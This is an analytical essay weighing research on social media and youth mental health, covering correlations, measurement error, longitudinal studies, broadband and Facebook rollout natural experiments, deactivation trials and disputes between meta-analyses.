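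Haidt's favourite comparison is with lead. The correlation between childhood lead exposure and adult IQ is about 0.11, and governments spend heavily to remove lead from water. The comparison shows that a correlation of 0.11 can matter. But governments act on lead because they have strong evidence that it damages the brain, and the size of a correlation can't show whether social media causes harm. The same lack of causal evidence weakens Orben and Przybylski's conclusion about policy. They acknowledged that they couldn't tell what caused the link, so they couldn't know how large the effect was either. In her thesis, Orben wrote that the effects were "probably" too small.

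Haidt also says that researchers have converged on the size of the correlation, citing a 2020 review by Orben that put it between 0.10 and 0.15. This range favors his side, because most of the links Orben found in the three surveys were smaller. In *Discussion*, another chapter of her thesis, she treats the range as an estimate from previous reviews that her own work set out to check.

### When teenagers misjudge their screen time

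Most of these studies ask teenagers how long they spend online, and few people know. If the errors are random, they weaken the correlation by a predictable amount:

observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of screen time × reliability of depression score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. Suppose the true correlation is 0.20, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for screen time and 0.8 for depression. The observed correlation would be 0.20 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.11, which is a little over half the true correlation.

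Correcting for measurement error would raise a correlation of 0.13 to 0.23, but the smallest correlations would stay small. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.03 would correspond to a true correlation of only about 0.05.

Correcting for measurement error doesn't make a correlation causal, because the correction also enlarges any part of the correlation that comes from confounding. The errors may not be random either. If depressed teenagers overestimate their use more than others do, the observed correlation could be too high. Researchers also measure confounders badly. Adjusting for answers to a crude question about family conflict removes only some of the conflict's influence, and the rest can still look like an effect of social media.

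### Following the same teenagers

Studies that question the same people repeatedly can compare them with each other or with themselves over time. Suppose Maya spends five hours a day on social media and is usually rather low, while Ella spends one hour and is usually cheerful. The difference in their moods could come from their families or temperaments. A within-person analysis tests whether Maya feels worse than usual after periods when she used social media more than usual. This removes the influence of anything about Maya that stays the same, such as her genes, but not of things that change, such as a bully joining her class.

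In 2025, Nagata and colleagues made the within-person comparison with data from a study of more than 10,000 American children who were 9 or 10 when it began. When a child's social media use rose one standard deviation (SD) above that child's own average, depressive symptoms were 0.07 to 0.09 SD higher a year later. Higher symptoms did not predict more use the following year. After Babel calls the difference in symptoms a medium-sized effect for this type of model, though it would be hard to notice in any one child.

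This is better evidence for Haidt than the British correlations, and it counts against Odgers's view that the link over time runs only from poor mental health to social media. After Babel reviewed three studies she had cited for that view, and only one supports it well. In that study, of 597 Canadian pupils, depression predicted girls' social media use a year later, but not the reverse. Among boys, the estimate for social media use predicting later depression was 0.145, with a range of uncertainty from 0.000 to 0.288. That result just missed statistical significance, but the study is too imprecise to rule out harm to boys. The second study, from Finland, measured activities such as chatting and sharing pictures instead of total time. The third, Hancock's meta-analysis, found no clear link over time in either direction.

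After Babel is less strict with the evidence on its own side. It cites Riehm and colleagues' study of 6,595 American adolescents, in which those who used social media for more than three hours a day had a 60% higher risk of problems such as depression and anxiety about a year later than those who didn't use it. The researchers adjusted for mental health one survey before they measured social media use, so a teenager who became depressed between the two surveys and then went online more could still make social media look like the cause. After Babel also counts a 2025 study by Grund and Luciana as showing that social media use predicts later depression. By its own description, the study tested whether emotional problems at about 9 predicted social media use at about 13. They didn't, but that leaves open whether teenagers who become depressed then use social media more.

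Studies seem more likely to find that social media use predicts later problems when their surveys are further apart. By Haidt's count in 2023, 24 of 33 studies with gaps of a month or more found this, compared with one of seven with gaps of a week or less. He thinks this is because heavy users who cut down feel worse at first, as addicts do. That could be true, but a longer gap also leaves more time for something else to go wrong in a teenager's life.

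### Why the newest studies disagree

Two analyses published in 2026 found little or no link between time on social media and anxiety or depression. Pedro (2026), in *Does Time on Social Media Predict Later Mental Health?*, describes Martina Zetterqvist and colleagues' study of more than 3,000 Swedish adolescents. Those who spent more time on social media at 15 had slightly more anxiety and depression five years later. The link disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences at 15, including emotional problems, impulsiveness, family background and parental support. The link was no stronger for girls than for boys. Cotton and Gleeson (2026), in *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?*, report pooling 37 studies of people aged 10 to 24 and finding only a very weak link.

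The Swedish result is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use at 15 does lasting damage, and particularly that it damages girls more. But it doesn't contradict Nagata's finding. The American children were around 10 to 13, the ages at which Haidt thinks girls are most vulnerable, and the researchers looked one year ahead. The Swedes were already 15, and adjusting for their emotional problems at that age would have removed any earlier harm from the estimate. The five-year follow-up was also long enough for a small effect to fade, or for a heavy user at 15 to become a light user at 18.

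Age could also help explain Cotton and Gleeson's weak average, since they combined 10-year-olds with people in their twenties. *After Babel* notes that the correlations in Hancock's meta-analysis were larger for adolescents than for young adults.

The children in Nagata's study are now about 20, so researchers could repeat the Swedish comparison with them and check whether those whose symptoms rose with their social media use at 11 or 12 are still worse off.

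## What followed when television, broadband and Facebook arrived

Studies that follow the same teenagers for years can't fully account for what else changed in their lives. Economists have therefore studied technologies that reached a whole town or college at once, comparing places that got television, broadband or Facebook early with places that got it later. A girl who becomes depressed may go online more, but her depression doesn't affect when broadband reaches her town. Most of these studies found harm to civic life or to young people's mental health. They are some of the best causal evidence for both Putnam's and Haidt's claims, but much weaker evidence of how much of a national decline a technology explains.

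### Subtracting one change from another

Suppose a social network opens to students at College A in 2005 but doesn't reach College B until 2007. Surveys in 2004 and 2006 find these rates of depression:

| | 2004 | 2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A (network opened in 2005) | 30% | 36% | +6 points |
| College B (no network yet) | 20% | 24% | +4 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 12 points | +2 points |

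The two colleges differed by 12 points in 2006, but the gap was already 10 points before the network opened. A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change at each college, which gives an estimated effect of 2 points rather than the 12 from comparing the colleges only in 2006.

The method's main assumption, which economists call parallel trends, is that both colleges would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the two colleges changed similarly in the years before 2005. If they did, that supports the assumption but doesn't guarantee that they would have continued to do so.

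Another problem arises when the colleges start at different levels. In the example, depression rose by a fifth at both, from 30% to 36% at College A and from 20% to 24% at the other. A recession might have raised every student's risk by a fifth, in which case College A would have reached 36% even without the network, and the network's real effect would be zero. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, explains that trends that are parallel in percentage points usually aren't parallel on another scale, and that a comparison is most believable when both groups start at about the same level.

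### Television and civic life

Putnam could not rule out that people watched television because they had already withdrawn from civic life. Olken (2009), in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?*, addressed this problem by comparing Indonesian villages with better and worse reception. Reception varied because mountains blocked the signal to some villages and private channels arrived unevenly. Where reception was better, people spent more time on television and radio, took less part in social organisations and said they trusted others less. Olken found particularly strong effects on local government activities and informal savings groups.

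Villages behind a mountain may differ from others in ways besides reception, such as being poorer or further from a town. The second comparison helps because the villages that got private channels first weren't necessarily the ones with the best terrain for reception. Together, the two comparisons are much stronger evidence than Putnam's correlations that watching television can make people less trusting and less likely to join groups.

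Olken found less support for Putnam's reasons for worrying about the decline. Putnam thought that regions with more clubs got better governments, but Indonesian villages with better reception were governed no worse, judging by the discussions at village meetings and by corruption in a road project. The Wilson Quarterly (2010) reports that fewer people came to meetings about the roads, but just as many were likely to speak, and they discussed the same number of problems. Perhaps the villagers who stayed at home had rarely spoken at meetings. A road project is a narrow test, though, and villagers might miss their savings groups for reasons unrelated to roads.

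The American evidence is about voting. Television reached some cities in the 1940s and others only in the 1950s, partly because the government froze new station licences between 1948 and 1952. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow, 2006) used these differences in timing to estimate that television accounts for between a quarter and a half of the fall in turnout since the 1950s. By coincidence, Putnam had given the same range in 1995 for television's share of the fall in social capital.

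Putnam mainly thought that television kept people at home, which is a poor explanation for not voting, since voting takes about an hour every two years. Gentzkow argues instead that television drew people away from newspapers and radio, which had more political coverage. When television entered a market, newspaper reading, radio listening and political knowledge all dropped sharply. Turnout fell most in midterm congressional elections, which newspapers covered extensively. This fits Putnam's observation that newspaper readers joined more groups. But people can lose interest in a congressional race and still take part in clubs, so falling turnout doesn't show that television reduced club participation.

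The speed of the effect also poses a problem for Putnam's argument. If newspaper reading dropped as soon as television arrived, television was changing the habits of people who were already adults. If it had drawn adults out of their clubs just as quickly, membership should have started falling in the 1950s, when most homes got a set. Instead, the share of eligible people who belonged to the main clubs kept rising until about 1960. Putnam can answer that the growth of colleges hid the damage, or that television mostly affected people who grew up with it. Comparing club records from cities that got television early with records from cities that got it late would help settle this.

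Studies of broadband's social effects have produced conflicting results. In parts of eastern Germany, the state telephone company installed lines in the 1990s that later proved unsuitable for ordinary broadband. Stefan Bauernschuster and two colleagues used this mistake to compare households, and reported in 2014 that they had found no evidence that broadband reduced social capital. Children's social activities had, if anything, increased. In Britain, Andrea Geraci and colleagues used the fact that connections get slower with distance from the telephone network's local node, and reported in 2022 that broadband had reduced civic engagement. Putnam's case against television doesn't automatically extend to every new screen, because people can use broadband for more than watching, such as inviting others to a club meeting.

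### Facebook's spread across American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. In between, it expanded to one college after another and required a college email address to join. By September 2005, about 85% of students at colleges with access had a profile, and in early 2006 nearly three quarters of users logged in every day.

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (*Social Media and Mental Health*, 2022) dated Facebook's arrival at 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of its front page, which used to list newly added colleges. They combined these dates with more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health from 2000 to 2008. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations, with a range of uncertainty from about 0.02 to 0.15. They calculate that this is equivalent to depression rising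 from 25% to 27% of students, and is about a fifth as large as the effect of losing a job.

The harm was greatest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness, and it grew with time. After five semesters of access, a student was about 50% more likely to be in therapy for depression, though few students were in such therapy to begin with. Rates of anorexia and bulimia hardly changed.

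Braghieri and colleagues found no sign that students had simply become more willing to admit to depression. Once they had Facebook, students were no less likely to skip the mental health questions and no more likely to report other stigmatised experiences, such as sexual assault or illegal drug use.

The most likely explanation is that students compared themselves unfavourably with their classmates. Facebook did more harm to students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority, because they had more parties to feel left out of. It also changed what students believed about their classmates' drinking, but not about their use of other drugs. We would expect this if they learned about college life from Facebook, where people posted about alcohol but not other drugs.

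The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined. That makes the estimate less useful for measuring Facebook's effect on its users but more useful for studying historical trends, because a national average also includes people who stay off a platform their friends use.

### Harvard and the community colleges

The comparison depends on colleges that already differed greatly. Facebook went first to Harvard and other elite universities, and reached many community colleges last. Eckles, who once worked for Facebook, points out that before Facebook existed, students in the first group already had worse mental health than those in the last. The gap was about as large as the effect Braghieri and colleagues attribute to Facebook. As in the invented example, two groups that start so far apart might not have moved in parallel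 without Facebook. Students at elite universities may also have adopted other internet services sooner.

Leaving out the first group lowers the estimate from 0.085 to 0.059, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving out the last group also makes the result insignificant. This is somewhat less damaging than it sounds, because dropping colleges makes any estimate less precise, and the fall to 0.059 could be due to chance. Braghieri and colleagues replied that the estimate should be expected to fall, since students in the first group had used Facebook for longer and some were more vulnerable. Eckles answered that if those students were more vulnerable, there is more reason to doubt that their mental health would have followed the same path as everyone else's without Facebook.

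In the semesters before Facebook arrived, the groups showed no clear sign of drifting apart, though the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest drift. Comparing students at the same college in the same survey addresses this concern better. In early 2006, a first-year at Harvard had been exposed to Facebook at college for one full semester, and a final-year student for more than three. Students with longer exposure did worse, and differences between colleges can't explain that. But this comparison assumes that the gap between older and younger students would otherwise have stayed the same. That assumption would fail if, say, the job market for new graduates had worsened in those years.

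The estimated effect also depends on the statistical method. The traditional method for analysing a staggered rollout partly compares colleges that have just got Facebook with colleges that have had it for a year. If harm builds up over time, students at the colleges that got Facebook earlier are still getting worse, so subtracting their change hides part of the harm at the colleges that have just got it. Using newer methods that leave out these comparisons, Braghieri and colleagues found that the effect grew after Facebook arrived, whereas the traditional method showed it staying roughly flat.

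On balance, this is fairly good evidence that early Facebook harmed students, but weaker evidence of how much it harmed them. Eckles remains unconvinced by the result but considers the approach promising, partly because it measures the effect of friends' use as well as a student's own.

### A quarter of the rise?

Braghieri and colleagues also estimated Facebook's share of the national rise in severe depression among college students. Between 2000 and 2019, the share of students who had been severely depressed at least once in the past year rose by 12.15 percentage points. Facebook's arrival at a college raised that share by 2.96 points, which is 24% of the national increase.

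They warn that this calculation relies on strong assumptions, namely that students' use of Facebook did not change much after 2004–05, that its effects stayed the same, and that the harm does not accumulate. Their own finding that harm grew with exposure casts doubt on the last assumption.

Together, the assumptions also place Facebook's contribution too early to fit Haidt's account. The vast majority of American colleges had Facebook by the end of 2005, so if its effect never changed or accumulated, nearly all of the 2.96 points should have appeared by about 2006. Yet the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose by 83% between 2008 and 2018.

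Social media could still have contributed to that later rise if students spent more time on it, if the platforms became more harmful, or if years of use did more damage than a few semesters. Each is plausible and would make the true share larger than 24%. But users may also have learned to cope with Facebook over time, which would make the share smaller. The rollout ended too early to show which happened.

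### Broadband and young people's mental health

Several studies have used the uneven spread of broadband in the same way. In Italy, access to high-speed internet depended partly on a town's distance from existing telephone equipment, which had not affected phone calls. In *Lost in the Net?* (2022), Donati, Durante and colleagues combined this variation in access with records of every mental disorder diagnosed in Italian hospitals between 2001 and 2013. They found that access increased disorders among younger cohorts but not older ones. Columbia Business School, where Donati works, reports that access raised the risk of hospitalisation by more than 20% for people born between 1985 and 1995, with no meaningful change for those born in the previous decade.

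Arenas-Arroyo, Fernandez-Kranz and Nollenberger (2022) found in *High Speed Internet and the Widening Gender Gap in Adolescent Mental Health* that faster internet worsened adolescent mental health in Spain, particularly among girls. They relied on the spread of fibre-optic cable by Telefónica, whose strength in each region depended more on history and politics than on the residents. As they explain on VoxEU, Spaniards already had slower broadband, so the result reflects the effect of faster connections, not of getting online for the first time.

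Haidt and Rausch cite similar findings from Germany, where people's ratings of their own mental health fell, and from England, where adolescents' wellbeing suffered most among those online for more than five hours a day.

The newest American study, *Broadband Internet Access and Adolescent Mental Health in the U.S.* (Churchill and Johnson, 2026), used surveys of high school students from 2009 to 2019, the years that matter most to Haidt. Students in states with more broadband access spent more time online, and each additional standard deviation of access was associated with a 9.3–16.5% relative increase in the share who had considered suicide. If 15% of students had considered suicide, for example, the share would rise to between 16.4% and 17.5%. The increase was largest among girls. Where access was greater, girls also reported more cyberbullying and dissatisfaction with their bodies, and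 boys were less likely to get enough sleep.

Other studies found benefits. Johnson and Persico (2024), *Broadband Internet Access, Economic Growth, and Wellbeing*, found that suicides fell in American counties as broadband arrived between 2000 and 2008. Poverty and unemployment fell too, and the gains were concentrated among people aged 25 to 64, who are most likely to benefit from new jobs. Gawai (2023) found that broadband reduced symptoms of depression by 5.3% among Americans over 50, mainly by making them less isolated.

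These findings don't contradict the studies of teenagers, and they lend Haidt's argument a little support. If towns with early broadband had been getting worse for some unrelated reason, such as a factory closing, older people's mental health should have suffered too. In Italy it didn't, so a general local decline is an unlikely explanation. A problem that mainly affected the young, such as a shortage of first jobs, could still explain the results.

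Haidt and Rausch say they found only one study that pointed the other way, Johnson and Persico's. There is at least one more. *Broadband Saves Lives*, by Wang, examined suicide among Americans aged 15 to 24 from 2006 to 2023. To avoid simply comparing states that chose to invest in broadband with states that didn't, Wang predicted each state's connections from its railway length in 1870 and its distance from major rivers and the coast. That works only if railways and rivers are linked to suicide today only through broadband. But they also influenced where cities grew, and city dwellers differ from rural people in income and gun ownership. The study is therefore weak evidence that broadband protects young people.

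### From one town to a whole country

Haidt and Rausch treat broadband as a stand-in for social media, which is reasonable because photos and videos loaded very slowly without it. But broadband also brought games, pornography and, in some places, work for parents. The cyberbullying and body dissatisfaction among American girls suggest that social media was part of the problem, but boys' lost sleep could just as easily have come from games.

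The dates also don't fit Haidt's account neatly. Italians born between 1985 and 1995 were mostly past puberty by the time smartphones were common among teenagers, so a phone-based childhood was not what harmed them. In the United States, home broadband spread largely during the 2000s, when, by Haidt's account, young people's mental health was still good. He could reply that broadband became dangerous only once platforms like Instagram existed. If so, the same increase in access should have done more harm after 2012 than before, which researchers could check with existing data.

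Early Facebook is a poor guide to today's platforms for different reasons. It was a desktop website with no feed of posts, and students used it mainly to look at people at their own college. TikTok mostly shows videos by strangers. If Facebook harmed students by making them compare themselves with classmates, TikTok might cause less of that comparison and affect its users in other ways.

College students are also not a substitute for 13-year-olds. Haidt thinks younger users are in more danger, but Braghieri and colleagues found weaker effects on younger students and first-years. This is only weak evidence against his view, because first-years had also had access to Facebook for less time, and nearly all the students were past puberty.

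Even a perfect local estimate has to be scaled up to explain a national trend, and the result depends heavily on how much exposure rose. Suppose the share of teenagers who had considered suicide went from 15% to 20% over a decade. By Churchill and Johnson's estimate, a rise of one standard deviation in broadband access would account for 28% to 50% of that increase, and a rise of half a standard deviation would account for 14% to 25%. Adding these percentages to Facebook's 24% would count some of the harm twice, because people use Facebook over broadband.

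Scaling up local estimates can also miss harm that spreads everywhere at once. Felton gives the example of news outlets that publish more negative stories because people share them on social media. Students at a college without Facebook would read the same stories, so a comparison between colleges would subtract this harm along with the recession and everything else the colleges had in common. Other effects can look larger locally than they are nationally. A county that gets broadband may attract employers from a neighboring county, so part of the benefit that Johnson and Persico found may have been a loss for the neighboring county.

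Felton knows of no formal method for estimating how much one cause contributed to a trend like the rise in teenage depression. The rollouts have a more basic limitation for studying long-term effects, because Facebook reached the vast majority of American colleges in less than two years, and after that hardly any were left without it for comparison.

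## What happens when people give up social media

Researchers can randomly assign people to leave Facebook and see whether they feel better. This avoids the confounding and reverse causation that weaken surveys. On average, people who cut down on social media feel slightly better than people who don't. Haidt and Rausch calculate from this small benefit that a two-week break could cut depression among young adults by a third, while Ferguson doubts that there is any benefit.

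### A typical trial

Most trials recruit university students. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled 32 trials with about 170 participants each. Participants were 23 on average, and 70% were women. Participants answer a questionnaire about their mood, and researchers then randomly assign some of them to quit or cut down while the others carry on as usual. Everyone answers the questionnaire again after the break, and the researchers report the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations (SD). According to ScienceBlog's *Governments Are Banning Teens from Social Media Without Any Evidence*, the average break across 40 trials lasted about 16 days, and half the trials lasted a week or less. Many allowed some use each day.

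A comparison group matters because people's moods change whether or not they give up social media. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes a trial in which people who left Instagram for a week had higher self-esteem and fewer symptoms of depression than before, but their improvement did not differ significantly from that of people who kept using it.

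### Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports by far the largest trials, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. In the weeks before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta put invitations at the top of adults' feeds. Fewer than 1% of the people invited took part, all of them willing to leave the platform for $25 a week. The trials randomly assigned 27% of participants to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and the rest for only the first week, so they measured the effect of five extra weeks away.

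Participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". Leaving Facebook improved a combined index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The average change was small, equivalent to about 4% of people moving up by one answer, such as from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once adjusted for the many other outcomes in the study.

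The effects may be small partly because people mostly switched to other apps. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer minutes on apps overall. Those who left Instagram spent 20 fewer minutes a day on it and moved essentially all of that time to other apps. The Instagram trial therefore compares Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing, and can't show what would happen if people spent that time with friends or sleeping.

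Women aged 18 to 24 gained the most from leaving Instagram, at 0.111 SD. Men of that age and older people of both sexes gained less than half as much, and their gains were indistinguishable from zero. This fits Haidt's view that Instagram is worst for young women, but Allcott and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance, and the differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant. In the Facebook trial, people over 35 gained more than younger users. Heavier users did not gain significantly more than lighter users on either platform, which counts slightly against the idea that heavy use causes most of the harm.

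Allcott and colleagues note that psychological distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. For people that age, the effect of leaving Instagram was about 17% as large. The researchers warn that the 17% figure is not Instagram's share of the trend, because a whole country adopting an app over 15 years could have a very different effect from one person leaving it for five weeks.

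Neither the election nor Meta's involvement is a strong reason to dismiss the results. Politically engaged users did not benefit significantly more than others, as they might have if election news had been the main problem. Some authors worked for Meta, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis, and the company could not block publication.

The trials also let researchers check survey methods. Allcott and colleagues analysed the same participants without using the random assignment and got misleading estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign, both when they compared different people and when they compared the same person over time. The errors had no consistent direction, so they don't support either side, but they are a good reason to give the trials more weight than the correlations.

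### Smaller trials and Project Mercury

Smaller trials give much more varied results. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier trials in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The estimated benefits ranged from 0.02 SD in a trial of 151 people to 0.47 SD in a trial of 140, with a weighted average of 0.11 SD. Trials this small can easily produce a very high or very low estimate by chance.

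Haidt and Rausch consider a 2025 trial by Davis and Goldfield especially important because it recruited young people who were already distressed. The trial randomly assigned 220 participants, aged 17 to 25, either to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks or to continue as usual. Those who cut down became less depressed, less anxious and less afraid of missing out, and they slept better. Both men and women benefited. The result is encouraging for the people who most need help, though contented teenagers might gain less.

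In a longer trial, *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, Collis and Eggers (2022) limited half of a group of students to ten minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat for nine weeks, and tracked what all the students did on their devices. The limit had no significant effect on wellbeing. Students under the limit sent more instant messages instead and spent as much time on their devices as before. Haidt thinks messaging friends is much less harmful than scrolling through a feed, so on his account this swap should have helped.

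Meta ran its own trial, Project Mercury, with the research firm Nielsen in 2020. It became public in November 2025 through documents that American school districts had obtained by suing the company. According to Meta's summary, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. One employee reportedly warned that hiding the results would be like tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. Meta called off further work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative".

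That decision reflects badly on Meta, which could have published the results along with its doubts or run a better trial. But Project Mercury adds only one more week-long trial to the evidence, and Haidt and Rausch don't say how large the benefit was.

Meta's objection was self-serving, but it could still be right, and it applies to almost every trial of this kind. Unlike patients in a drug trial, who may not know whether their pill is real, people who leave Instagram know they have left and have probably read that it is bad for mental health. As the psychologist José César Perales told Science Media Centre Spain, this creates expectations that can affect the results. Participants who expect to feel better may report feeling better, and even a small bias of this kind could produce an apparent benefit of 0.2 SD. The review *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*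 rated 22 of its 23 studies as low quality, partly because of this problem.

Researchers can reduce the effect of expectation by giving the comparison group something to expect as well. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a trial in which the comparison group took up an alternative activity. Allcott and colleagues had their comparison group leave the platform for a week, so everyone knew they were in a study about deactivation. They found effects much smaller than the usual 0.2 SD. Expectation might explain some of the gap, but their participants were also older than the students these studies usually recruit, and they gave up only one platform.

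### Why two meta-analyses differ

In 2024, Ferguson pooled 27 experiments on cutting down social media use and found an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations (SD), with a range of uncertainty from −0.018 to 0.197. Because the range included zero, he concluded that the experiments undermined the claim that cutting down would improve adolescents' mental health. Burnell and colleagues found a benefit of 0.17 SD, with a range from 0.08 to 0.27.

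These results are closer than they seem, because their ranges overlap and a true benefit of 0.1 or 0.15 SD would fit both. Burnell and colleagues also thought their result gave "only weak support" to restricting social media. The two analyses still differ in which experiments they included, what those experiments measured and how long they lasted.

Ferguson included some experiments that did not test a reduction in social media use, whereas Burnell and colleagues included only those in which participants had to cut down or quit for a set period. Excluding a few studies can also change the results within one meta-analysis. When Burnell and colleagues removed problematic cases, the benefit for anxiety rose from 0.17 to 0.28 SD, while the benefit for depression fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The change for anxiety is larger than the gap between Ferguson's average and Burnell's. Haidt and Rausch give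 the figures without the problematic cases in their main text and the figures with them in a note.

The choice of outcome has a similar effect. Haidt's side argues in *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments* that its claim is about anxiety and depression, so general wellbeing is the wrong test. David Stein, another critic of Ferguson, used only the experiments in Ferguson's set that measured symptoms of anxiety or depression, and the average rose to 0.22 SD. May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, pooled ten trials that measured depression and found a benefit of 0.25 SD, even after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

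Broad measures of wellbeing can also show a benefit from giving up social media. Burnell and colleagues found almost the same effect on positive outcomes such as life satisfaction (0.17) as on negative ones such as depression (0.18). *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, a 2026 analysis of 35 studies, found a larger improvement in wellbeing (0.36 SD) than in depression (0.22 SD).

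The fiercest argument is about length. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, divided Ferguson's experiments by how long they lasted. Breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175 SD, and breaks of more than a week made them feel better, by 0.156 SD. A few short experiments can therefore pull the average down a long way. If they carry a fifth of the weight, the result is:

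0.2 × (−0.175) + 0.8 × 0.156 ≈ 0.09

That is almost exactly Ferguson's average. Haidt and Rausch explain the early harm as withdrawal that later passes.

Withdrawal is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. The 2026 analysis found that longer breaks reduced depression more, whereas Burnell and colleagues found no consistent effect of length. The trials by Allcott and colleagues lasted longer than any of the seven earlier trials they reviewed, yet had some of the smallest effects. In *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, a week of restriction did not increase people's desire to use social media. In *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments*, Stein attributes the weak results to short experiments that did not measure mental health, so the cause could be what the experiments measured rather than how long they lasted.

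Haidt and Rausch are inconsistent about what counts as a short break from social media. They describe the single week of Project Mercury as "sustained abstention". But when *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) found no significant benefit from quitting, they replied that most of its trials had lasted about a week or less. They also made a better objection, that the paper measured mood and life satisfaction instead of depression.

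Daily measurements would test the withdrawal theory more directly. If the theory is right, the same people should feel worse for a few days after quitting, and then feel better than they did before they quit.

### From a small benefit to a third less depression

In their estimate, Haidt and Rausch add the pooled benefit of 0.22 SD, or 1.54 points, to every young adult's wellbeing score. This moves the average from 1.43 to 1.65 SD above 41, the cutoff for probable depression. On a bell curve, the share of people below the cutoff falls from 7.7% to 5.0%, a 35% reduction. If everyone then went back to their old habits, the share would rise by about half, back to 7.7%.

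The estimate does not depend much on the exact spread of scores. With an SD of 9 points instead of 7, the share below 41 would fall from 13.3% to 9.2%, which is still a drop of about 31%. It depends much more on the size of the benefit:

| Source of the estimate | Average benefit (SD) | Share below 41 afterwards | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, wellbeing, without problematic cases | 0.22 | 5.0% | 35% |
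| Burnell and colleagues, all outcomes | 0.17 | 5.5% | 28% |
| Allcott and colleagues, women aged 18–24 leaving Instagram | 0.111 | 6.2% | 19% |
| Ferguson, all outcomes | 0.088 | 6.5% | 16% |
| Allcott and colleagues, adults leaving Facebook | 0.060 | 6.8% | 11% |

The lower rows are only rough comparisons, because the studies used different questionnaires and Allcott's participants left a single platform. But if the largest trials are more reliable than the small ones, the fall is probably much smaller than a third.

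The calculation also assumes that everyone gains the same amount. If a fifth of people gained 1.1 SD and the rest gained nothing, the average would still be 0.22 SD. But if the people who gained were spread evenly across the scale, the share below the cutoff would fall by only 19%, to 6.2%. If the most depressed people gained more than average, the fall could be larger than Haidt and Rausch estimate. Davis and Goldfield's results show that distressed people can benefit, and Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference between people who started in better and worse moods. Equal gains are therefore a reasonable assumption, though the trials don't establish it.

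A more serious problem is that, in this model, everyone who crosses the cutoff started less than 1.54 points below it. Someone who moves from 40 to 41.5 no longer counts as probably depressed but may feel much the same. The scale measures wellbeing, and a low score is not a diagnosis. Saying that many people near the cutoff would feel slightly better is safer than saying that a third of clinical depression would disappear.

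The 2026 analysis found that cutting down on social media reduced symptoms of depression by 0.22 SD, a benefit similar to the one Haidt and Rausch used. It then used data on how many people worldwide use social media to estimate that a short reduction could prevent 17.5% of cases, about half of Haidt and Rausch's estimate of one third. Both estimates assume that a benefit among volunteers would also appear across a population, including people who don't want to cut down.

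Most trials measure mood at the end of the break, so they can't show whether the benefit lasts. This also weakens Haidt and Rausch's comparison with childhood maltreatment, whose effect on depression they put at about 0.22 SD. The figures match, but maltreatment can affect people for decades, while the social media figure is based on how volunteers felt after a few weeks.

### No one under 16

None of the 40 trials that Lind, Schueller and Odgers reviewed included people under 16, the group that age limits would affect. ScienceBlog reports that the few participants under 18 were probably university students. Haidt and Rausch think that trials on students could greatly underestimate the harm of heavy use during puberty. Lind and her colleagues point out that when meta-analyses find benefits from giving up social media, the benefits tend to be larger for older participants, which suggests that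 younger people would benefit less. But Burnell and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, and we can't infer much about 13-year-olds from a difference between 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds.

Researchers could start to fill this gap by asking willing families to try a few months without social media. They could measure depression with a standard questionnaire, state in advance that they would analyse girls separately, and check on the children again after the break. They would also have to decide whether to recruit children one at a time or in groups of friends, because a girl who leaves alone may lose touch with everyone who stays.

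## Effects on whole groups that individual tests miss

A girl who gives up social media alone might benefit less than she would if her classmates gave it up too. Suppose her wellbeing score is 50 while everyone uses Instagram. If she quits alone, she sleeps better but stops hearing about parties, and her score stays at 50. If Instagram disappeared, her friends would find another way to arrange parties and her score would rise to 54. A perfectly run trial of quitting alone would show no effect, even though Instagram lowers her score by 4 points.

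### Why trials of individuals can mislead

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that trials like this often miss how social media affects a society. One of their examples is an experiment covering 61 million people during an American election, in which Facebook let users tell their friends they had voted and see how many others had. This led to about 60,000 extra votes from the people who saw the feature, or about one for every thousand people in the experiment, and another 280,000 through their friends. A researcher who counted only the direct effect would have missed more than four fifths of the total.

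Researchers can find such spillovers if they look for them, as they did here by checking whether users' friends voted too. The example doesn't show that depression spreads in the same way.

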